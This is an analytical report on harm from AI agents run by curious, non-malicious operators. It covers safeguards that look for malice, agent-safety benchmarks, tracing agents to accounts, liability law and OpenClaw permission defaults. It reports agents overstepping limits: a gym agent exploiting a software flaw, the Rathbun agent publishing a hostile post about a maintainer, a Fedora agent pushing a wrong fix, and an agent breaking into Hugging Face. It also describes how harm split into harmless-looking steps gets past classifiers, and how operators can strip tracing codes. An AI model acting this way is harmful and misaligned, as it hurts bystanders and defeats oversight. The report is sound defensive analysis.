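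The category shows the limits of laws that punish only intended harm, since these wouldn't cover experimenters at all. An operator who runs an agent to see what unexpected things it will do also can't easily claim afterwards that unexpected behavior was unforeseeable, although the exact harm may still have been.

The category is of almost no use to people securing a target, such as a server or a company network. A curious person's agent can exploit a weak password as easily as a criminal's can, and defenders can't use the operator's interests to predict where the agent will go, because the operator often doesn't know either. Defenders are better off with a scale of ability like RAND's, as long as its lowest level accounts for what an amateur can now do with an agent.

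## Do safeguards that look for malice miss these operators?

AI companies built many of their safeguards to act on signs that a user intends harm, such as a request for malware or an effort to hide who is behind an account. These safeguards often miss hobbyist experimenters, who give few of those signs. But a model may still refuse a destructive goal that somebody set as a joke, and a company can close an account without showing that its owner meant harm.

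### Refusals

A safety-tuned model declines a request that looks harmful, whoever sends it, which is probably why ChaosGPT's second agent would not help. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a refusal closer to the Rathbun case. Accounts that probably belonged to a Chinese company's social media team asked ChatGPT for comments insulting the dissident Li Ying, and the model refused to write personal attacks on him. It might well have refused a hobbyist who asked for the same insults.

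Refusals also work without a company watching. An open-weight model on a home computer still declines requests, unless somebody has removed its safety tuning.

However, in most of the known experiments, the initial instructions contained nothing for the model to refuse. The harm came from steps the agents chose later, so the models would have had to detect it partway through.

### Harm built from harmless-looking steps

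Two studies tested whether models detect harm when the request doesn't make it obvious. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones, along with 53 simulated tools, including web search and a command line. The researchers varied how well each harmful request concealed its purpose and how many steps the task required, with three levels of each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tasks, and six specialists checked them and marked the harmful steps.

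When the models had to choose their own tools, GPT-5 refused about 78% of the harmful tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 39%, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, 16%. Nearly every model refused less often as a task's purpose became harder to see. Task length had no consistent effect. Some models refused the longest tasks more often, but Ma and colleagues think this was because the agents couldn't plan those tasks, not because they had detected the danger.

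Six of the eight models almost always refused at the start or not at all, stopping partway through fewer than 6% of the harmful tasks. GPT-5 stopped partway through 57% of them, and on average it completed only 14% of a task's harmful steps, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stopping partway matters most for hobbyists, whose goals usually look fine at the start. Refusing at the start can also limit harm. One large Qwen model made almost all its refusals then and completed only 24% of the harmful steps.

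When Ma and colleagues asked the models beforehand whether a harmful task might cause harm, the models answered yes more than 99% of the time, then carried out many of the tasks anyway. A scaffold that made the model answer that question before acting might help, but the study didn't test this. The scaffold would also have to repeat the question during the work, because a hobbyist's goal may give the model no reason to answer yes at the start.

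In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) focused on harm that is visible only when several steps are viewed together. Each of their 2,653 cases splits a harmful aim into steps that look like routine computer work. They ran the cases in isolated environments on three scaffolds (OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Code and a program called IFlow), mostly with open-weight models. Another model then read the full record of each run and judged whether the agent had done the harm.

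The share of cases that ended in harm ranged from 20% to 90%, depending on the model and scaffold. On OpenClaw it ranged from 24% to 71%. The scaffold could matter as much as the model. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, caused harm in 20% of cases on Claude Code and 80% on IFlow. Feng and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that OpenClaw was consistently worse than Claude Code. Kimi K2 caused harm much more often on OpenClaw (71%) than on Claude Code (25%), but its successor, Kimi K2.5, caused harm much more often on Claude Code (78%) than on OpenClaw (50%).

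Harm also became more common over successive steps. With one Qwen model on OpenClaw, the judge found harm in 30% of cases after the first step and in 68% after the third. Checking only the first request would have missed more than half of the cases that were harmful after the third step.

These percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because both teams designed their tasks to be harmful. Feng and colleagues also started with more than 8,000 candidate cases and dropped those that didn't run properly with one of the models they later tested, which may have made the results look worse.

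### Why an operator with nothing to hide looks the same

In both studies, there was a harmful purpose for a safeguard to find. A hobbyist has no such purpose, but the requests may look much the same to a safeguard, as a series of ordinary steps. MJ Rathbun looked up a programmer's public record, compared it with its own work, wrote a blog post and shared the link, all of which a journalist might do. AI Village's agents found an address, wrote a thank-you note and sent it. To detect the harm, a safeguard would have to assess how the people affected would feel about the post or the note.

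Better detection of hidden intent would therefore not help much here. It might uncover a criminal's plan from context, but Rathbun's operator, if the published account is true, had no plan to attack anyone. A safeguard would have to predict what the agent was about to do to someone else.

In other ways, a hobbyist's agent should be easier to catch. Criminals reword their requests when a model refuses, but a hobbyist who isn't trying to get past a safeguard has no reason to disguise anything. The agent's own notes can also reveal what it is doing. Rathbun labelled its search of Scott Shambaugh's record "Research the target", so checking the agent's commands might have caught something that checking its operator's messages would have missed. So the failure rates in the two studies could be too high or too low for hobbyists.

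### Classifiers on prompts and outputs

A classifier is a separate program, often a small language model, that labels text as safe or unsafe. A company can run one on everything users send and everything its model produces. It detects misuse only when the text resembles the kinds its makers trained it to recognise.

Feng and colleagues tested four freely available classifiers on their cases. None flagged more than 5% of the cases when given only the first step. When given every step, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 27%, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17%. The largest Qwen3Guard has about thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest but did no better, so the problem is probably the classifiers' training examples.

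The classifiers processed only the wording of the tasks, not the agents' actions. They were also small, and the AI companies' own classifiers may be much better. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic, for example, checks individual requests to its most capable models and blocks activities such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. These blocks should stop a curious person as readily as a criminal, since they depend on what the person asks for. But they may not cover unwanted emails and unfair blog posts, which are much less serious than ransomware.

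A company could make its classifiers or models stricter, but they might then block more harmless requests from ordinary users. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-Mini refused 76% of the harmful tasks but also 10% of the harmless ones. When the researchers told it which tools to use, it refused 35% of the harmless tasks. Such refusals aren't inevitable, because one of the Qwen models refused 74% of the harmful tasks and none of the harmless ones.

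Anthropic has considered how to score the risk from people who experiment without meaning harm. Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact to calculate risk, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues instead added scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact. One reason was that a beginner playing with a coding agent might accidentally produce an exploit that can spread between computers. The beginner's intent is "effectively zero", so multiplying would give a risk of zero even though the exploit works.

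Anthropic's method adds its scores for intent, the model's contribution and impact, so a curious user can attract attention even with an intent score of 0. For example, invented scores of 0, 30 and 20 add up to 50, whereas multiplying them would give 0. But Guru and colleagues don't say whether any of the 832 accounts belonged to such a user, and their score covers cyberattacks, not the nuisances that hobbyists' agents have mostly caused.

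### Usage policies and account bans

The companies' rules don't depend heavily on motive. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from harassing people, distributing spam, running bots that claim to be human, or exploiting security flaws without the system owner's permission. It also makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools and browsers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban harassment, defamation, spam and "unsolicited safety testing", which might cover someone who sets an agent loose to show how badly it behaves. In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI tells users not to conceal that AI is involved.

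Some rules mention a purpose, such as Anthropic's ban on compiling dossiers on people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". But most of the rules about agents describe conduct.

Several well-meaning operators would probably have broken Anthropic's current rules. Andrew's gym agent ran on Claude and exploited a flaw in the gym's software. AI Village's Claude agent found an email address that Rob Pike's profile didn't show, and Anthropic bans collecting non-public contact details without permission. Rathbun's post is harder to judge, even assuming one of Anthropic's models wrote it. Anthropic bans shaming and bullying individuals, but the example in its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* is a coordinated campaign across several platforms or accounts, whereas Rathbun published one hostile post.

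Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to prove intent before they act. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of breaking its rules. OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". Users can appeal in both cases.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the January and July editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the later period it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one in ten of those appealed. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so the totals don't show whether hobbyist experimenters are among those banned. Some bans may have nothing to do with harm, because Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts from countries it doesn't serve.

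A company can act only on problems it notices, and they are harder to notice when an operator spreads the work over several providers, as Rathbun's operator did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes malicious users who also use different models at different stages.

The people affected could report the agent, but they often don't know whom to tell. Anthropic requires agents that communicate with the public to disclose that they are AI, but the disclosure doesn't have to name Anthropic or the model. Even when an operator follows the rule, a victim may not know which company to contact. Shambaugh had this problem because nobody has identified the model behind Rathbun.

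OpenAI required developers to wait for approval of their applications until October 2022, and to register them until November, according to the change log in its policies. It then switched to monitoring for violations, and so relied more on noticing problems afterwards. Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT appeared about five months later. Under the earlier rules, a reviewer could have asked what a program was for before it went live, without suspecting its author of anything. However, it's unclear whether a hobbyist running someone else's free software would have had to register.

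### Two stunts that OpenAI stopped

In January 2025 an engineer who calls himself STS 3D attracted attention with a video of a motorised rifle he had connected to ChatGPT. When he told it that they were under attack from the front left and front right, it swung round and fired what looked like blanks at the walls. He seems to have meant it at least partly as a joke. He called the machine "Skynet build version 0.0.420.69", after the AI in the *Terminator* films, and rode it like a mechanical bull (Tangermann, *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull*).

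OpenAI told him to stop. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, a spokesperson said that the company forbids people to use its services to build or operate weapons, or to automate some systems that could endanger someone. The company did not accuse him of wanting to shoot anyone. It said that it had "proactively identified" the violation before Tangermann asked about it. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the video had gone viral, so OpenAI may have learned of the rifle from the video.

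In the other case, Victor Miller of Cheyenne, Wyoming, filed papers to run for mayor in 2024 but gave the name of a chatbot, VIC, to appear on the ballot. He said that VIC would make all the political decisions and that he wanted to help his town. OpenAI shut down the tools behind VIC and another AI candidate, according to CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024).

These cases show that a provider can stop a stunt without evidence of malice, and that openness makes a stunt easier to find. A criminal wouldn't have posted the video or filed the papers. But the two projects involved weapons and politics, which OpenAI restricts. Neither was an agent left to work unattended, and there is no comparable public record of a company stopping an agent of that kind. OpenAI evidently hadn't stopped ChaosGPT before its second video, although the first was public on YouTube.

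### Threat-intelligence reports

AI companies also employ investigators who look for organised misuse and publish some of what they find. OpenAI's report on the Chinese campaigns shows what they look for. The users connected through VPNs, which disguised their location, because OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China. They posed as Americans, and likely fake accounts on X posted the results. One group asked ChatGPT to polish its internal reports on avoiding detection by social media platforms. A typical hobbyist, even an anonymous one, does none of this.

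The published misuse cases rarely resemble hobbyist experiments. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had reported disrupting more than 40 networks, involved in activities such as state repression, scams, cyberattacks and covert influence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. OpenClaw appears in that report as software that criminals attack.

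Investigators may still come across hobbyists without reporting them. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A company could ban thousands of people for running nuisance agents and have no reason to write about any of them. Some amateurs do appear in the published cases. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic's report describes an operation in which Chinese undergraduates produced exploits, though that is much more deliberate than leaving an agent running to see what it does.

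### Identity checks and trusted access

For some dangerous subjects, companies block certain requests by default and let people apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Guru and colleagues, the cyber program covers riskier tasks that both attackers and defenders perform, so that security professionals can keep using the models. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have.

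Such schemes handle curious operators better than the other safeguards do, because the company doesn't have to detect a bad motive. Someone who wants to see whether an agent can break into a network stays blocked until they apply, and a reviewer is unlikely to accept "to see what happens" as a reason. A verified security researcher might still run a careless experiment, but the company would at least know who was responsible.

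Identity checks are limited in scope. Hobbyists' agents have caused most of their known harm by sending email, writing blog posts, renting servers or offering code to volunteer projects, and nobody needs special permission to do these things. Extending identity checks to all such activities would affect millions of ordinary users to catch a few experimenters.

Running a model locally removes most of these safeguards because no AI company handles the requests. The classifiers that Feng and colleagues tested are free to download, but an operator would have to choose to install one. The table assumes an operator who has an innocent goal and hides nothing.

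| Safeguard | Signal needed | Reaches a curious operator on a hosted model? | Reaches one on a local model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A request or step that looks harmful | Sometimes, mainly when the goal is openly destructive | Sometimes, if the model still has its safety tuning |
| Classifiers | Text that resembles known kinds of misuse | Sometimes, mainly for subjects such as hacking | Only if the operator installs one |
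| Usage policies and bans | Conduct that the provider notices and suspects of breaking its rules | Yes, if the provider notices, which is likelier when the stunt is public | No, because there is no account with a model provider |
| Threat-intelligence investigations | Organised, deceptive or criminal activity | Rarely | Rarely, and only through traces on other services |
| Identity checks and trusted access | A request for a restricted capability | Yes, but only for the restricted subjects | No |

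## Can the operator be found and held responsible?

An operator who meant no harm may still owe a victim compensation, and can sometimes be guilty of a crime. But somebody has to find the operator first, and the victim usually knows only an account name. The account's owner may not be the person running the agent.

### The Fedora case

Fedora is a free, Linux-based operating system that relies heavily on volunteers. On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson of its testing team wrote to one volunteer about what looked like an unsupervised AI agent working from the volunteer's account. Joe Brockmeier covered the affair for the Linux news site LWN in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026).

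The account had assigned dozens of bug reports to itself, although its owner did not maintain the software. It had closed others with comments that restated the problem or gave confident but questionable advice. It had also proposed an incorrect fix for Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. When a maintainer objected, the account posted AI-written justifications until the maintainer gave in and accepted it. The Anaconda team later reversed that change, but two related ones had already gone out in a release, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*.

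The volunteer soon replied that someone had stolen his login details and that he had not been running the agent. Williamson noticed that the GitHub account the volunteer now gave as his own was an hour old, and that his emails did not read like his earlier ones. Williamson set out three possibilities on Fedora's mailing lists. A thief might have used the accounts before the volunteer got them back, the volunteer might have been running the agent all along, or a thief might still control the accounts and be writing the emails. Williamson said he didn't know which was true.

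The episode reminded a member of the Anaconda team of XZ, a widely used compression tool. In 2024 programmers discovered that a contributor to XZ had spent years earning its maintainer's trust before planting a hidden way into other people's computers. The Anaconda developer said only that the early stage of such an attack might look like this. On Hacker News, one commenter was sure it was an early attempt at an XZ-style attack, and another put it down to "garden variety disrespectful behaviour". A third thought the volunteer might have let an agent run wild and then tried to cover it up.

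The evidence doesn't show whether the account was stolen. The odd emails could have come from a thief or from an embarrassed owner who had asked a chatbot to write his excuses. Williamson reviewed the account's activity on the bug tracker, which had first looked suspicious on 7 April, and found nothing openly malicious. That is only weak evidence against an attack, because an attacker trying to build trust would begin with harmless changes. The account also assigned dozens of bugs to itself, which was likely to draw attention that an infiltrator would want to avoid. It's FOSS reports the theft as fact, but Daniel Berrangé, a long-standing contributor, accepted it on Fedora's developer list only "if we take them at their word".

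Fedora could protect itself without knowing whether the volunteer or a thief using his account ran the agent. It removed the account's permissions, and Williamson checked the account's work and warned other projects. But the difference matters a great deal to the volunteer, because Fedora's policy makes human contributors accountable for work they do with AI. Applying that policy to him is fair only if he ran the agent.

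### Tracing an agent to an account

The agent used the volunteer's account to post. If it ran on a hosted model, it also used an account with the model's provider, and that account might belong to someone else. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the second account.

The victim can see what the agent did but not whose model it uses, while the provider has a record of each request and the account that sent it but can't tell which session harmed the victim. Large companies have this problem too. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI. The two companies were investigating separately, and the source became clear only when they connected their findings.

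Chocron and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team.
2. That body places distinctive text, such as the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19", where the agent will read it, and notes the time.
3. The agent's scaffold passes the text to the model, so the code enters the provider's records.
4. The authorised body sends the code and a narrow time window to each provider, which searches its records for that period.
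5. A provider that finds the code can warn the account's owner or suspend the account. It can also help the authorised body investigate, subject to legal process.

Chocron and colleagues distinguish benign operators, who don't seek the harm, from malicious ones. They assume that a benign operator won't try to remove the code. A malicious operator may use software to rewrite all incoming text, which would destroy a code but preserve the text's meaning. For malicious operators, the authorised body therefore plants a secret combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking. The provider then uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of these features.

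For benign operators, a text search found the simple code whenever it reached the model. It didn't always get there, because software that prepares web pages for an agent may strip out or summarise parts of them. Even when another language model had condensed the page, the codes that Chocron and colleagues plotted got through more than 60% of the time, but their chart shows only the top 8 of 30 results. Codes in visible text and file names got through more often than codes in hidden parts of a page.

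The method for malicious operators is less precise. In conversations, it found 96.4% of the marked sessions but also wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. For a hypothetical provider with 100,000 sessions in the time window, that would mean about 1,500 false matches. A stricter setting cut the false matches to 0.2%, or about 200 sessions in the same example, but found only 79% of the marked ones. When an operator knew the full list of possible features and rewrote any that appeared, detection under the first setting fell to 19%.

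Most hobbyists should be on the easy side of this division. MJ Rathbun, for example, kept reading and answering comments for days after its attack on Scott Shambaugh. GitHub could have put a code in a comment and asked the main providers to search for it. Although Rathbun's anonymous operator used several providers, whichever one handled that comment would have had the code. Any text that is long enough and unique within the time window can also serve as a code. A provider that still had the records could therefore, in principle, have searched for the comment in which Shambaugh rejected the agent's work.

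The method's main limit is that it can't trace agents running on local models, which Chocron and colleagues exclude from their study. It also requires providers to cooperate, and the researchers tested it on their own agents and data, not on a company's live records. The method finds an account rather than a person, so if the agent used a stolen key, the search would lead to the victim of the theft.

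Victims in the United States already have a slower option, which is to sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court to order a website or provider to identify the account's owner. Judges often want evidence of a real legal claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigations are good enough for individual incidents, and worry mainly that there will be too many to investigate. But a volunteer who has lost an afternoon dealing with somebody's agent would probably spend far more on even one lawsuit than it could recover.

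### Which laws require intent

Once a victim has found the operator, the operator's state of mind matters again, but how much depends on the offence or claim. The table covers the main possibilities under American law. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk.

| Offence or claim | State of mind about the act | Fault needed for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crime of intentional damage to a computer | Knowingly sent a program, code or command | Intended the damage |
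| Federal crime of reckless damage | Intentionally got into a computer without authorisation | Was reckless about the damage |
| Federal crime of causing damage and loss | Intentionally got into a computer without authorisation | None |
| Negligence | No particular intention | Failed to take reasonable care |
| Defamation of a private person | Published the statement, or carelessly let it appear | Was at least careless about whether it was true |
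| Defamation of a public figure | The same | Knew it was false, or had serious doubts and published anyway |

The three crimes come from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). For a first offence, intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison and reckless damage up to five, if the consequences are serious enough, such as losses of $5,000 in a year or damage to ten computers. Causing damage and loss without intent or recklessness carries up to one year.

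### Intent to get in and intent to do damage

The leading case on an experimenter who caused more damage than he intended is *United States v. Morris* (1991), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. A jury had convicted Robert Morris over his 1988 worm, and he appealed. At the time, the law punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and causes a loss of at least $1,000 by damaging information or preventing its use. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole offence, so the government had to prove that he meant to cause the loss.

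The court disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the law. The 1984 version had stated the mental requirement twice, once for accessing the computer and once for the damage. In 1986 Congress removed the second mention. A House committee had called the new offence a "malicious damage" felony, which gave Morris some support, but the judges gave more weight to the wording and structure of the law.

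Morris also pointed out that he had permission to use several computers on the network, and argued that he had at most exceeded that permission. The judges replied that he had exploited faults in the mail program instead of using it to send mail, and that his worm guessed passwords to computers where he had no account. They upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

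Other courts have taken the same view of damage. The law professor Orin Kerr cites *United States v. Sablan* (1996), in which the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a similar argument. Congress has since rewritten the offence into the three crimes in the table. Two of them still don't require intent to cause damage, so wanting to demonstrate a weakness or measure the internet is not a defence to either.

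But *Morris* is less of a threat to people who run agents than it might seem. Morris designed his worm to break into other people's computers, whereas a hobbyist who tells an agent to "grow my following" may not expect it to break into anything, so the access may be unintended. The Ninth Circuit's *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019), a model jury instruction, lists intentional access without authorisation as the first thing the government must prove, so recklessness about the damage is not enough on its own. According to the *Morris* opinion, Congress chose the word "intentionally" in 1986 partly to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and a hobbyist's access might fit that description.

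Courts have had little reason to examine whether a defendant knowingly gained access without permission. Kerr notes that defendants who disputed their state of mind had generally admitted that much and denied only that they meant to do damage. An agent's operator could deny both. A prosecutor's best answer would probably be that the operator found out what the agent was doing and let it continue, but it is unclear whether leaving a program running amounts to intentional access.

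Most of the harm that hobbyists' agents have done involves no break-in. Rathbun used its own GitHub account and blog, and AI Village's agents sent email from their own accounts. The hacking law almost certainly doesn't apply to either. Whether it applies in the Fedora case depends on who was in control. If a thief used the volunteer's password, he broke into the account, which is a crime even if he only wanted to amuse himself. If the volunteer ran the agent, he was using permissions that Fedora had given him.

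Victims can also sue under the same law, but only if the operator violated it and the harm is serious enough, for example losses of at least $5,000 in a year. A maintainer who lost only a weekend to unpaid work would have trouble showing harm that serious.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. A hobbyist's lack of care may be easy to show, because a reasonable person would probably not give an agent a public blog, instruct it to hold its ground, and then tell it to answer complaints by itself.

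The last condition is the main obstacle. American and English courts readily compensate people for carelessness that injures them or damages their property, but are reluctant to do so for purely financial losses. Wasted time and annoyance are even harder to claim for. Someone whose files an agent deleted would have a better case than someone who spent a day checking false bug reports.

Unwanted messages pose a similar problem. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent emails criticizing the company to thousands of its staff. The California Supreme Court held that this did not count as interfering with Intel's property, because the emails had not damaged its computers or stopped them working. By that reasoning, AI Village's thank-you notes would be lawful, while an agent that crashed somebody's mail server might not be. The main American anti-spam law doesn't help either, because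 it covers commercial email.

Many legal systems treat dog owners more strictly once they know their dog is dangerous. Courts don't have an equivalent rule for software, but an operator's knowledge also matters in ordinary negligence. An operator might reasonably claim not to have foreseen the trouble before the first complaint, but it is much harder to justify a decision to keep the agent running afterward.

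### Defamation

Shambaugh would have faced several difficulties in bringing a defamation claim over Rathbun's post. In the United States, a plaintiff must normally identify a false statement of fact. The post's main accusation, that prejudice explained Shambaugh's decision, is arguably an opinion, which American law generally protects if it rests on facts that the reader can see. The details the agent invented would be a better basis for a claim if they were damaging.

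The victim must also prove fault, and the standard depends on who the victim is. A private person usually needs to show only that the publisher was careless about the truth. Publishing an agent's accusations about a named person without reading them seems to qualify. A public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Lawyers call this "actual malice", although it doesn't require spite. An operator who never read the post had no opinion about whether it was true, and the law doesn't recognise an agent as having a state of mind. A public figure could therefore find it harder to sue over an agent's post than over one a person wrote.

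This problem would be smaller in England, where people who sue for libel don't have to prove that the publisher was careless. They must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, and the publisher must then prove that it was true or establish another defence.

American courts have begun to consider defamation by AI. In 2025 a Georgia court dismissed a claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as an embezzler. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes and on the fact that the journalist had not believed the story. A hobbyist whose agent publishes an accusation for anyone online to read would find both arguments harder to use.

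The law is also unsettled on what an operator must do after learning of such a post. Some American courts have held people responsible for defamatory notices that others put up on their property, if they knew about the notices and failed to remove them. A judge might apply the same reasoning to a blog that an operator's agent writes. That would matter for Rathbun's operator, who learned of the complaints and left the post online.

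### The European Union's exemption for personal use

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that supply AI systems and for "deployers", the people and organisations that use them. Most hobbyists are outside the rules for deployers. The exemption, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers people using AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". The Act's definition of a deployer, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, also excludes them. Lawmakers knew this might leave others exposed. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, an explanatory passage in the Act, repeats the exclusion and adds that using an AI system may affect people other than the deployer.

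The exemption is still in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, changed other parts of the same article but not the exemption. It also banned using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, but only where the deployer uses the system for that purpose. According to an explanatory passage, the ban does not cover accidents.

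An agent on the open internet is less certain to count as "purely personal". EU data protection law has a similar exemption, which the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer put details about her colleagues on a website, apparently without meaning any harm. The court held that this was not purely personal, because anyone on the internet could read it. A court could say the same of an agent that publishes posts about strangers. But the AI Act also says "non-professional", which does describe a hobbyist, so the comparison may not hold.

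The exemption also covers only deployers' duties under the AI Act. The amended Act leaves data protection law intact, so an operator whose agent publishes a stranger's details might break that law even if the AI Act doesn't apply. Claims for carelessness depend mostly on each country's own law, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for common rules on AI liability.

### "It was a social experiment" and "the agent did it"

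An operator who says "it was a social experiment" is describing a motive, and most of these laws don't depend on motive. The excuse may help against a charge of intentional damage, and a judge might consider it in sentencing. But it could weaken the defence to a claim of negligence or recklessness, because the operator has more or less admitted to expecting surprises. An operator who had also read about earlier cases like Rathbun's would find it even harder to claim ignorance of the risk.

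An operator can't shift the blame to an agent, because an agent is not a legal person and can't be sued or imprisoned. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to avoid responsibility for its chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong information about a discount, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the airline owed its customer a clearer duty than a hobbyist owes a stranger. California has gone further. Since January 2026, its law has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

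The same words are much more useful as evidence of what the operator knew. If the agent chose on its own to break into a computer, its operator may not have had the intent that the hacking law requires. A prosecutor would need to prove that intent beyond reasonable doubt, probably from the agent's logs and the operator's messages. This gives careless operators some protection from criminal charges, but malicious operators can also claim that the agent acted on its own. That claim is less believable if the operator has read complaints from victims, which show what the agent is doing.

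## Which measures work whatever the operator's motive?

A motive-neutral safeguard limits what an agent can do, or for how long, without anyone having to work out why its operator started it. A spending cap, for example, stops a thief and a curious student at the same amount. The makers of agent software can build in such limits, but operators can usually remove them. Operators can't remove limits set by the websites their agents use, even if the model runs on their own computer.

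### What OpenClaw allows by default

OpenClaw gives operators four levels of supervision, according to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*:

- "Read only" lets the agent read files in its own folder but not change them or run commands.
- "Ask me" requires a person to approve any command that isn't on a list of permitted ones.
- "Auto-review" has another AI model judge those commands first and pass doubtful ones to a person.
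- "Full access" lets the agent run commands without review.

OpenClaw has long favoured full access. In May 2026 its agents ran commands without approval unless the operator changed the settings. The project defended this as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). Full access was still the default in August, and in October OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* still called running without approval the "default trusted-operator model". By November its *Permission modes* recommended automatic review for coding agents, and operators had a command to select it. *Safer Than YOLO*, also from OpenClaw, gives the project's principle as "protect people without taking away operator choice".

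Other defaults are also permissive. Version 2.0 left sandboxing off, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app*. A sandbox is a sealed-off part of the computer where a program can do less damage. An agent with the messaging tool can send messages across chat apps.

OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as conservative, which is accurate for the rules on who can contact the agent. On most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent privately gets a code that the operator has to approve. This protects the operator from people who might manipulate the agent, but does little to stop the agent from harming strangers.

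Defaults have probably become more important since version 2.0, which moved much of the configuration out of the initial set-up. Stricter ones are possible. An OpenClaw-based product blocks all commands on the host computer until the user permits some, according to Kilo's *Exec Approvals*. Nvidia's NemoClaw restricts an agent's network access and file changes from the moment of installation, according to NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?*

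### Approval before publishing or buying

Requiring approval for every public post would have given MJ Rathbun's operator a chance to stop the attack on Scott Shambaugh. OpenClaw's command approvals might not have, even though the agent used GitHub's command-line tool, because an operator can approve a tool permanently. Unless that approval also restricts how the agent uses the tool, the agent can then post anything with it. Automatic review can also miss an attack, because the reviewing model receives the command and some details about where it will run, and may not be able to tell from a command to publish "post.md" that the file insults somebody.

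Requiring approval works better against neglect. If a command needs approval and nobody is available to give it, OpenClaw now blocks the command by default. An agent on the "Ask me" setting would therefore get stuck soon after its operator lost interest, at least on tasks that need new commands.

In AI Village, for example, after the organisers banned unsolicited email, the agents built a website where people could ask for help. According to AI Digest, they asked the organiser for approval and spent the afternoon checking for a reply that never came. Nobody received an unwanted message, but the agents achieved very little.

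That is a serious drawback for people who run agents to see what they do. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that the more access agents have, "the more fun and interesting they're going to be", but also the more dangerous. Frequent prompts may also lead people to approve requests without reading them.

A scaffold could interrupt the operator less often by asking for approval only when an action affects outsiders or spends money. In Anthropic's Claude Code, standing permissions don't cover deleting certain critical folders. A scaffold could likewise exclude first messages to strangers from standing permissions. But nobody has compared how much harm agents do with and without such a rule.

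### Limits on money, time and access

A spending limit has to block purchases, because a warning may arrive too late, as it did in the DN42 scan. Since July 2025, Amazon Web Services has offered new customers a free plan under which they can't be charged. It ends after six months or when the customer's free credit runs out. A hobbyist on such a plan could still waste the credit, but not thousands of dollars. Prepaid credit for AI models has the same effect if it doesn't renew automatically.

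Someone who runs a model at home gets no bill, and so may not notice a forgotten agent. A time limit is more useful there than a spending cap. OpenClaw lets operators restrict a scheduled job to certain hours or delete it permanently, but they have to remember to do so. An expiry date would stop the job even if they forgot. It wouldn't replace a spending cap, though, because the DN42 agent ran up its bill well before its key was due to expire.

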